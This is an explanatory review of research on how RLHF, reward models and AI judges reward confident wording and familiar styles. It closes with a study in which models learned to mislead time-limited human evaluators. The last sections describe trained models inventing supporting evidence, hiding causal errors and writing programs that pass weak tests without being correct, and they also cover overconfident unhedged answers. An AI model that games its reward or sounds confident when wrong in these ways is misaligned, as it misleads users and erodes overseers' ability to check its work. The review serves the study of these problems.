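Zhou and colleagues compared models at different stages of training to find out where confident wording comes from. They tested three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family: a base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, and a version trained with RLHF. They also compared Meta's LLaMA-2 base models with their chat versions. The models trained with RLHF produced more strengtheners than hedges, while the base and imitation-trained models did the reverse.

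The prompts may explain why this differs from the datasets, in which strengtheners did slightly worse than plain texts. Of the 49 prompts, 40 included an instruction to express certainty or doubt, which discouraged plain statements. Without such an instruction, only about 5% of answers contained a strengthener or a hedge. If the companies' reward models ranked the three kinds of wording as OpenAssistant's did, a model choosing between a strengthener and a hedge would get a higher reward for the strengthener.

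Confident wording was a poor guide to accuracy. Across nine models and 284 multiple-choice questions, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers were right 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Because hedged answers were less likely to be right, a model that stops hedging removes a warning that readers could have used.

Models tested more recently also give most of their wrong answers without hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers sounded assertive. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so a reader who trusted every unhedged answer would still often be misled.

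### How readers treat a plain statement

The harm done by a missing hedge depends on how readers understand a plain statement. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities, each with the opening of a reply from an imaginary AI agent, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up later. Participants relied on the answer 89% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, 86% when it was a plain statement and 10% when it was hedged.

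People relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I think it's" 44%, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52%, and "I am certain it's" 96%. If training replaces "I'm not sure, maybe it's" with "It's", readers will accept many answers they would otherwise have checked, even without a claim of certainty.

In a second experiment, three new groups of 25 people answered 50 questions each, this time with Marvin's full answers. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. They saw the result after each question. In one group, right answers always came with strengtheners and wrong answers always came with hedges. That group made the correct decision 97% of the time.

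For another group, Marvin was overconfident at first, giving five wrong answers with a strengthener in the first 20 questions. Participants relied on these wrong answers 73% of the time. This may have been reasonable, because about ten of the 15 answers with a strengthener in those rounds were right, so relying on all of them would still have gained points. A person who followed the markers would have decided correctly in 15 of the 20 rounds, or 75%, and participants averaged 76%.

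The stronger evidence of harm comes from the remaining 30 questions, when Marvin's wording matched its accuracy again. The group that had started with the overconfident Marvin made the correct decision only 86% of the time. The third group, which had started with an underconfident Marvin that hedged five right answers, did worse in the early rounds (66%) but reached 98% in the later ones. People apparently recovered much more easily from misplaced hedges than from misplaced certainty. The overconfident Marvin also made its users slightly more likely to rely on hedged answers (9%, against 3% in the control setting), even though all the hedged answers were wrong.

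The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants. The damage lasted for 30 questions in a single session, which doesn't show how long it would last in ordinary use. Raters who never learn which answers were right don't experience even this short-term damage.

### Reward models and stated confidence

Models can also express confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Two models trained on preferences, one with reinforcement learning and one with DPO, gave mostly high ratings. Earlier versions of the same models, without that training, used more of the scale.

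To see whether the reward encouraged this, the researchers took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a line stating the confidence as a random number, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. They scored the answers with ArmoRM, a reward model, and with Tulu 2 DPO, a language model whose probabilities imply a reward.

| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
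|---|---|---|
| Better answer scored above worse one, no confidence stated | 92% | 75% |
| Better answer with low confidence scored above worse one with high confidence | 41% | 64% |
| Same better answer: high-confidence version scored higher | 97% | 60% |
| Same worse answer: high-confidence version scored higher | 87% | 59% |

ArmoRM and Tulu both favoured high confidence, in worse answers as well as better ones. A single line of text was enough to reverse ArmoRM's ranking of many answer pairs. Tulu's bias was much weaker, but it hardly depended on which answer was better.

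Raters probably didn't teach the reward models this preference directly. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets rarely contain confidence scores. The models must have generalised from something else, perhaps confident wording or a link between high numbers and good ratings.

### Two ways to reward accurate confidence

Leng and colleagues proposed two changes to RLHF, neither of which needs a list of correct answers. Both are designed for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

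The first, PPO-M, corrects the reward model before training the policy. It starts with pairs in which the chosen answer is clearly better than the rejected one, and makes two copies of each answer, one with high stated confidence and one with low. The reward model then trains on this penalty, where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model:

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

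The first term is small when the chosen answer scores higher with high confidence than with low confidence, and the second is small when the rejected answer scores higher with low confidence than with high. If high confidence adds one point to every answer's score, the first term is 0.31 and the second is 1.31, so training mainly reduces the reward for confidence in rejected answers. Because the formula never compares a chosen answer with a rejected one, the researchers used it only to adjust a reward model that could already distinguish the two.

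The adjustment worked on the tested model. Before it, the reward model scored the high-confidence version of a worse answer higher 94% of the time, and afterwards 38%. For better answers, the figure also fell, from 97% to 64%. When no confidence was stated, the model picked the better answer almost as often as before (83% before, 82% after).

The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and corrects each reward during training:

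1. The policy writes an answer and states its confidence, which the method rescales to a number s between 0 and 1.
2. The method removes the stated confidence and scores the answer alone, giving r̂.
3. It compares r̂ with a running average of recent rewards, m. After each batch of answers, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch's mean.
4. The policy receives the reward r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − m) × (s − 0.5).

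If the running average is 1, an answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 with a stated confidence of 9 out of 10, but only 1.4 with a confidence of 2. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 with a confidence of 9 and 0.6 with a confidence of 2. Higher confidence therefore increases the reward only when the answer scores above the running average.

Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and tested them on six sets of questions. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging these gaps. If a model says 90% and is right 70% of the time, the error is 0.2. Averaging their results over the six sets gives the following:

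| Training | Llama, direct answers | Llama, step-by-step answers | Mistral, direct answers | Mistral, step-by-step answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| PPO-M | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| PPO-C | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

PPO-M had a lower calibration error than ordinary PPO in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and PPO-C did in all 24. Both methods stayed close to ordinary PPO in accuracy and in scores on conversational benchmarks.

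The table gives weaker support to the claim that RLHF causes overconfidence. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but it raised the calibration error in only 11 of the 24 comparisons. One reason is that PPO also made the models more accurate. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems solved step by step rose from 55% to 74%, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if the model remains nearly certain of everything. The models were also already very overconfident. Before RLHF, Llama got only 12% of the same problems right when it answered directly, and its calibration error was 0.86, so it must have claimed near-certainty almost every time.

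Ordinary PPO training also didn't include requests for confidence scores, so the reward model's preference for high scores could have little effect. The row with those requests is a better test, because the uncorrected reward model scored answers that included a confidence score. In that row, Llama's calibration error rose above its starting level in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a counting task with direct answers, the error was 0.497 and the accuracy 50.3%. These add up to 1, so Llama stated full confidence in practically every answer. Mistral changed much less, so the effect depends on the model.

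Lower calibration error doesn't mean that a model's confidence helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. Leng and colleagues also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. PPO-M and PPO-C reduced the models' overconfidence but mostly did little to improve this separation. Averaged over the six sets, the score stayed between 0.52 and 0.60 for both methods and for ordinary PPO. The only clear improvement was in Mistral's step-by-step answers, from 0.56 to 0.60.

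The reward formulas may be partly responsible. Under PPO-C, the reward is linear in stated confidence. The policy therefore gets the most reward by stating 10 out of 10 when its answer is expected to score above average and 0 otherwise, rather than an intermediate value such as 7. Both methods also use preferences or reward scores to determine which answers should get high confidence. If those favour a polished mistake, the policy learns to state high confidence in it.

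The researchers got better separation when they added the PPO-M penalty to DPO. For Mistral's step-by-step answers, the average rose from 0.56 to 0.66 and the calibration error fell from 0.33 to 0.18. Some of the improvement came from the extra training data, because ordinary DPO on the same pairs, without stated confidence, reduced the calibration error to 0.24.

### Reward models in 2026

Newer reward models still penalise hedges. Fein and colleagues tested OpenAssistant's model and four more recent ones, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark. They compared answers that began "The answer is" with the same answers introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The first column of figures shows the range across four question sets, and the second shows the average drop in how often the reward model scored the right answer above a wrong one.

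| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer scored above the same answer without a hedge | Drop in accuracy when the right answer was hedged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 27–39% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 3–24% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 6–63% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 1–10% | 27.1 points |

All five models generally rated a direct wrong answer above a hedged one. The exception was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with believable wrong answers, where it rated the hedged version higher 63% of the time. OpenAssistant's older model had the smallest drop in accuracy, but on school mathematics it did no better than chance even without hedges, so it had less accuracy to lose.

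The first column measures how consistent the preference is, not how strong. A reward model that deducted a hundredth of a point for every hedge would favour the direct version every time. The drop in accuracy, which averaged 22.6 percentage points, is more informative because it depends on whether the penalty outweighs a real difference in quality. In 15 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, a direct wrong answer scored higher than a hedged right one more than half the time.

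Fein and colleagues found the penalty even on questions where a reward model had scored a wrong answer above the right one. Since the model had undervalued the right answer, hedging that answer should have raised its score. But on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Skywork's Llama model still scored the direct version higher 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.7% when it had ranked the answers correctly. Fein and colleagues also developed a way to reduce the penalty inside a trained reward model, one of several attempts to remove such biases.

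### Whether a right answer should always beat a hedged one

Fein and colleagues judged the reward models against an ideal ranking of answers, from highest score to lowest: direct and right, hedged and right, hedged and wrong, direct and wrong. The first three could tie.

Zhou and colleagues' reliance experiment supports this order. Readers mostly accept direct answers and look up hedged ones. They benefit most from a direct right answer, are misled by a direct wrong one, and lose a little time checking a hedged answer, whether it is right or wrong. In the Marvin game, these outcomes were worth 1, −1 and 0 points.

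But a ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the reader, a wrong one is worth -L, and looking the answer up is worth 0. A model that is right with probability p should answer directly only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). This threshold is 50% if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, as in the Marvin game, but 90% if it does nine times as much harm, as it might with a drug dose.

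A reward model could even match the ideal ranking and still train a policy to almost never hedge. Suppose it gives the four kinds of answer scores of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0, in the order above. If the model has probability p of being right, a direct answer scores p on average, and a hedged one scores 0.1p + 0.01(1 − p). Hedging scores higher only when p is below about 1%. The sizes of the gaps between scores matter as much as the order, but Fein and colleagues' ranking specifies only the order.

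The ranking also rewards lucky guesses, since a model that states a coin-toss guess as fact and happens to be right outranks one that makes the same guess and admits it. *MetaFaith* (2025) includes a prompt offering the model a reward for wording that matches its internal confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. This standard is closer to what people mean by honesty, but raters can't apply it because the answer doesn't show them the model's internal confidence. It also gives full marks to a model that is sincerely certain and wrong. Correctness is easier to check, and if the gaps in reward between ranks were well chosen, bluffing still wouldn't raise a model's average reward over many questions.

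Answering "I don't know" is a further option, outside the four. A scoring guide in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an entirely wrong answer 1 out of 5 if it is confident and 2 if it is not, and gives 3 for declining to answer. This makes sense if readers might remember a wrong suggestion. But a model that scores well by declining may also decline questions it could have answered, so this guide too needs to score right answers far enough above declining.

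The ranking is a reasonable minimum for short questions with settled answers. A reward model that scores a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one fails under any of these standards.

### AI judges and tied answers

Developers who replace human raters with AI judges may introduce a similar penalty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five language models as judges by adding hedges and strengtheners to answers without changing their content. When marking GPT-4's answers against a reference answer, Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of the correct ones in their original form but only 48% with a hedge added. For the larger Llama 3 70B, acceptance fell from 95% to 92%. Strengtheners also lowered acceptance, but by less.

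People in the same study showed no such bias and judged answers by correctness rather than wording. This is evidence against a general human dislike of hedges, although the task may have made the bias unlikely. Many of the questions were easy to settle, such as how many milliseconds are in five seconds, and a person who knows the answer doesn't need to judge by tone. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, where checking was harder, raters reported more errors in cautious answers.

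Some of the judges' penalty may also come from awkward wording. In one test answer, 5 seconds is "very confidently the same as" 5,000 milliseconds. Datta and Baitalik (2026) found that such wording can create an apparent bias. In an 80-item pilot described in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, a student workshop paper at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, their judge accepted 95% of right answers when they were assertive but only 60% when they were hedged. When they inspected the hedged sentences, they found that some were unnatural or ambiguous, especially in Hindi.

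They rewrote the sentences and ran a larger test with 320 factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which always had the reference answer. When it marked answers one at a time, the penalty disappeared, and it accepted 99.8% of assertive correct answers and 99.9% of hedged correct answers.

The result changed when the judge had to say which of two answers was more correct:

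| Pair | Assertive answer won | Hedged answer won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer right, assertive answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were right, the judge almost always chose the assertive one, although it could have declared a tie, as it usually did when both were wrong. The judge was asked about correctness, so a legitimate preference for a direct style can't explain this. Datta and Baitalik suggest that the assertive version may have won because its form was closer to the short reference answer. They tested only one judge with one set of instructions, so other judges may behave differently.

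Tone almost never outweighed the facts in this test, but hedging greatly reduced the accuracy of Fein and colleagues' reward models. Much of the difference is probably due to the reference answer, which showed the judge, but not the reward models, which answer was right.

A judge that uses tone only to break ties can still teach a policy to stop hedging. A capable model often produces several right answers to the same question, and if the judge compares them in pairs, the hedged answers lose to the confident ones nearly every time. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the gap in quality from how often one answer beats another, so 1,276 wins in 1,280 comparisons count as a large gap even when the difference was trivial. Marking each answer separately avoids this problem for questions with a reference answer, but developers use comparisons mostly for questions without one.

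## Fluent imitation and familiar wording

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. The developers of one model, Vicuna, put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such models had acquired ChatGPT's knowledge or mainly its writing style.

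The researchers gathered about 50,000 conversations that users posted on the website ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 from chatbots on Discord. They trained GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA to reproduce the answers, using up to 150 million tokens. About 70 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. Three workers judged each pair. The researchers left out programming and non-English prompts because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably.

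The workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. That figure includes ties, so it suggests rough parity rather than superiority. For example, if workers rated 40% of pairs as ties and split the rest evenly, the figure would be 70%.

The models did much worse on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Model | Before imitation | After imitating ChatGPT broadly | After imitating short factual answers |
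|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Broad imitation also did not improve scores on MMLU or a programming test, however much data the researchers added, but it did change the model's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% of the time after the most training. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's answers to be authoritative in tone before imitation training and 99% after only 20 million tokens of it.

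Some of the drop on Natural Questions may come from the scoring, which credits only exact matches with a reference answer. A model that has learned to chat can lose points for a correct answer in the wrong form. The gain in the last column, after training on 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs, may also be partly due to the model learning the expected form.

A more serious gap is that the workers' ratings and the benchmark scores were for different answers. Gudibande and colleagues argue that workers missed factual errors because the answers sounded confident and were well organised, but they did not count the errors in the answers the workers rated. In their example, a question about two reinforcement learning algorithms, the imitation model's answer followed the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a summary, but the researchers judged its content completely wrong.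 Many everyday prompts instead ask for a piece of writing, and a good imitation of ChatGPT may deserve a high rating on those.

The workers' ratings partly tracked real ability, though they greatly understated how far the models were behind ChatGPT. The ratings levelled off as the researchers added imitation data, but rose when they used a larger base model, which also improved the benchmark scores.

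### Later models trained on others' outputs

Imitation can improve a model's reasoning, contrary to the claim that it teaches style but not ability. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested successive versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Its developers first trained the "Think" version on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The base model solved 56% of school mathematics problems, and the Think version solved 92% after this imitation stage. Later stages added only one more percentage point.

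However, the base model could already solve at least 94% of the problems when given 16 attempts at each, so imitation made it reliable at something it could sometimes do. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' 2023 view that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use what it learned earlier. The result also fits their success with narrow imitation, since the worked solutions covered the kind of problem on the test.

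A model can't use reasoning to work out a fact, such as an actor's name, that wasn't in its training data. So the Olmo result doesn't overturn the 2023 finding on factual knowledge, though that finding comes from models that are now very old. The lasting lesson for raters is that a model can learn an expert's style from far less data than it needs to learn what the expert knows.

### A preference for probable text

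Imitation models borrowed the manner of one admired system. Raters may also have a more general liking for familiar wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and trace it partly to the ease of reading familiar text. They measure how typical an answer is by the probability a base model gives it, and write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log π_base(y)

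Here r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the weight raters give to typicality. The full equation has another term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when comparing two answers to the same prompt. If α is above zero, the more predictable of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and fitted

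log-odds that A is rated more helpful than B = α × (ℓ_A − ℓ_B)

where ℓ is the answer's average log-probability per token. With Llama 3.1 405B as the base model, α came to 0.57, and with GLM 4.5 it came to 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving an answer from one standard deviation less predictable than its rival to one standard deviation more predictable raised its chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points.

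Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A rambling or garbled answer is both improbable and unhelpful, even if its facts are right, so α may partly measure a reasonable preference for clear writing. The equation also has no term for length. Later words tend to be easier to predict than the first few, so a longer answer can have a higher average probability, and raters often favour longer answers for other reasons.

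The researchers also tested four other preference datasets with five base models. The models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one 54% to 62% of the time. These datasets mostly lack separate correctness ratings, so the result may only mean that better answers were more predictable. One of them, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's judgements instead of people's.

### How common answers crowd out rare ones

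Training multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(β × reward). Putting the reward with typicality bias into that formula gives

π*(y) ∝ π_base(y) × exp(β × r_true(y)) × exp(αβ × log π_base(y))

The last factor equals π_base(y) raised to the power αβ, so

π*(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × r_true(y))

(Zhang, Yu and colleagues write the exponent as 1 + α/β, because their β multiplies the KL penalty.)

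Suppose someone asks for a one-word name for a cat, and the base policy suggests Luna 60% of the time and Juno 40%. The names are equally good, so without typicality bias they have the same reward, and the split stays at 60 to 40 however hard the developers optimise. If α is 0.57, raters choose Luna in 56% of comparisons. At β = 1 the exponent is 1.57, which raises the odds of Luna from 1.5 to 1.5^1.57, or 1.9, and makes the split 65 to 35. The split is 83 to 17 at β = 5 and 94 to 6 at β = 10.

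This calculation works for one-word answers, but the published α doesn't carry over directly to longer ones. The researchers fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole text, so α must be divided by 100 for a 100-token answer. At β = 10 the exponent is then about 1.06 instead of 6.7, and even at β = 100 it is only 1.57.

The bias can still matter because long texts differ greatly in total probability. If one of two 100-token stories has an average log-probability per token 0.4 higher than the other, its reward is 0.23 higher, and a β of 10 multiplies its odds by about 10. Narrowing still occurs under this model, but it is far milder than inserting 0.57 into the formula would suggest.

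### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Models' outputs become less varied after alignment training. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites a measurement by Yang and Holtzman in which the number of plausible next steps fell from about 12 in base models to about 1.2 in aligned ones. In an example from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, a model received three separate requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". All three stories opened with the disappearance of a woman called Elara, whose side of the bed was cold.

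Their remedy, verbalized sampling, requires no training. The user asks for five answers at once, each with its probability. They reason that if a model always returns the most typical reply, asking for one story will produce the most typical story, while asking for a distribution will produce a typical distribution. Given the same opening line, this method produced stories about an email from a departing friend, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing at his turntables.

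By an automatic measure of differences in meaning, the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one answer at a time. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

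For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for five at once. For poems and stories, asking for probabilities as well seems to have helped more than it did for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many right answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities when asked for a plain list and 87% when asked for probabilities too. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%.

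The improvement, whatever its size, is weak evidence about why models lost variety. A model that writes five stories in one reply can make each differ from the one before, which would increase variety whether raters, example answers or something else had reduced it.

### Other reasons for lost variety

Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, at each stage of training. Variety fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after training on example answers, and to 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the drop therefore came from imitation, before the model was trained on any comparisons. Typicality bias in the comparisons could explain at most the remainder.

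The example answers that a model imitates can be narrow. Karouzos and colleagues tracked variety in two versions of Olmo 3 across 15 tasks. The Think version, which imitated only two models, lost 62% of the base model's variety during imitation and 4% during DPO. The Instruct version continued from the Think version's imitation stage with answers from more sources and regained some variety, which left it 38% below the base model before DPO. It then lost another 23 points during DPO. Some of its DPO pairs used GPT's judgements, so even that second loss can't be attributed to human preferences alone.

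Sometimes a habit has a more specific origin. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. The paper also cites a study by Liu in which imitation preserved variety and DPO reduced it, so the training stage that most reduces variety seems to differ between models.

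Chat models receive each message inside a template with markers that show who is speaking. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that these markers also narrow what a model writes, even when the sampling settings encourage unusual words.

Training can make a model's answers less varied by removing mistakes, and that loss of variety does no harm. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a narrowing among correct answers. The narrowing among correct answers made up less than 10% of the lost variety on one programming test, around 60% in mathematics and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions. In creative writing, where the loss can't be divided this way, both trained versions of Olmo lost 63% of the base model's variety, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

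DPO and reinforcement learning can also reduce variety when raters have no preference for typical text, because strong optimisation amplifies even random errors in the reward. If typicality bias is the cause, training should specifically favour the base model's most common answer among equally good ones. Comparing models trained with and without typicality balanced in the ratings would test this better than measuring a fall in variety.

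A related experiment gives the idea only weak support. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two families of 7-billion-parameter models write short stories at each stage of training, then judge pairs of stories by the other family. The trained models' stories were more predictable than the base models', by 7% to 9% per token in one family and 24% to 25% in the other. Almost all of that change came from imitation. When asked which story was better, the trained models hardly favoured predictable stories more than their base models had. The best estimates of the increase were all below one percentage point, although the data don't rule out an increase of up to five points on the most unequal pairs. Training also made the judges more sensitive to length.

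This evidence is about AI judges, and human raters could still have the bias. But it shows that a model can learn to write predictably without learning to prefer predictable writing.

### Reward models and house styles

Text can be typical of one family of models without being common in general. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models respond to such house styles. They took 4,800 answers written by 24 language models in reply to real users' prompts, and measured how closely each answer resembled the writing of ten models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families:

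style score for model m = log-probability per byte under m − median log-probability per byte under the other nine models

Subtracting the median removes most of the effect of wording that every model predicts easily. An answer full of stock phrases scores near zero when all ten models assign it high probability, while an answer that is likely only under Qwen models gets a high score for Qwen.

All five reward models gave higher rewards to answers resembling some models' writing and lower rewards to answers resembling others'. The correlation between resemblance and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value. For individual models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, which accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in how the answers ranked. The newest reward models were about as sensitive to these resemblances as the oldest.

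Fein and colleagues call this contamination of the reward. That may be too strong, because a capable model's usual phrasing can accompany better answers, and the style score doesn't hold quality fixed. Rewriting the same answer in the styles of several model families would separate the effect of style from that of quality. Still, the public datasets used to train reward models contain many answers from these families, so a reward model could easily learn to treat a familiar style as a sign of quality. If so, a policy could raise its reward by drifting towards a favoured family's phrasing, much as the 2023 imitation models won over crowd workers by writing like ChatGPT.

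## The experiment on misleading time-limited evaluators

The crowd workers who rated imitation models nearly as highly as ChatGPT may have missed factual errors, but nobody counted the errors in the answers they rated. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used tasks with known right answers, so they could check every human judgment. People approved more of the model's answers after RLHF than before it, although the model was right about as often.

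Other researchers soon cited the study as proof that RLHF misleads people in practice. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), for example, calls it a "powerful, real-world demonstration". Three researchers then re-ran part of the code and found that, on most of the reading questions, neither the model nor its reward had enough information to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Correctness, approval and the training reward

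Wen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reward:

- Correctness is what developers want. Establishing it can take several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training.
- Human approval is the verdict of a person with limited time.
- The training reward is an automatic stand-in for human approval, such as a reward model.

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF can raise human approval without raising correctness. This is harder to notice than many known cases of reward hacking, in which the policy exploits a flaw in the training reward and produces text that any reader can see is bad. Because the policy receives only the training reward, the tricks it learns from that reward must also work on people who had no part in its training.

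### Stories, programs and evaluators

The first task used QuALITY, a reading test with stories of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B to imitate example arguments, then trained it further with PPO in two separate runs. One run used a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on such arguments, and the other used a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

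The second task was to write programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for its problem, an average of 34. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule based on a pilot study in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule rewarded a program for passing the two easiest benchmark tests for its problem. The rule's results had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63), and a correlation of 0.49 with true correctness.

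For the stories, the team hired 45 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and kept 35 after a trial. Those they dropped included people who simply agreed with the model. Evaluators could see the story on screen and had three minutes to judge each answer. Most people need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token story, so evaluators could only skim it or search for a relevant passage. For the programs, the team kept 10 of 20 students, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct judgments. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

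### More approval without more correct answers

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Without this restriction, the rate could have risen just because training removed the obvious errors and left the subtle ones.

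An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance, partly because "not sure" counted as rejecting the answer, which was an error whenever the answer was right. Evaluators also seem to have become less willing to accept right answers. If half the answers were right both before and after training, a 24-point rise in acceptance of wrong answers would alone have raised approval by 12 points. Approval rose by only 6, so acceptance of right answers must have fallen by about 12 points.

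The evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540 before), so they did not become careless. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, which means the result did not come from a few gullible people.

In a further test with 160 of the questions, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correctness instead. Its answers became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people much less than those of the models trained on the proxies, so the proxies caused much of the harm. But this test doesn't show whether the proxies' flaws resemble those of an ordinary reward model.

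### What made the wrong answers convincing

On the stories, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but what had sometimes been irrelevant or absurd now supported the chosen answer. Before RLHF, the model also sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent, and their mistakes about cause and effect were harder to spot. These observations come from evaluators' comments on selected examples, so they don't show how much each change contributed. But they suggest that apparent evidence and consistency can win approval for wrong answers, as can the assertive tone that hid errors from Hosking and colleagues' raters.

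The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on tests. They usually wrote only a few simple ones, and wrong programs could pass them all. In one example, the program written before RLHF passed 58% of the benchmark's tests and the one written after passed 27%, but only the earlier program failed the evaluator's first test. The training reward consisted of passing two easy tests, so it is not very surprising that the model learned to write programs that pass similar tests written by people.

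Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but hardly better than chance on the model trained with RLHF. They concluded that unintended misleading may differ from misleading that is trained deliberately. Alternatively, the RLHF model may have had no internal sign that its programs were wrong.

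### The missing text

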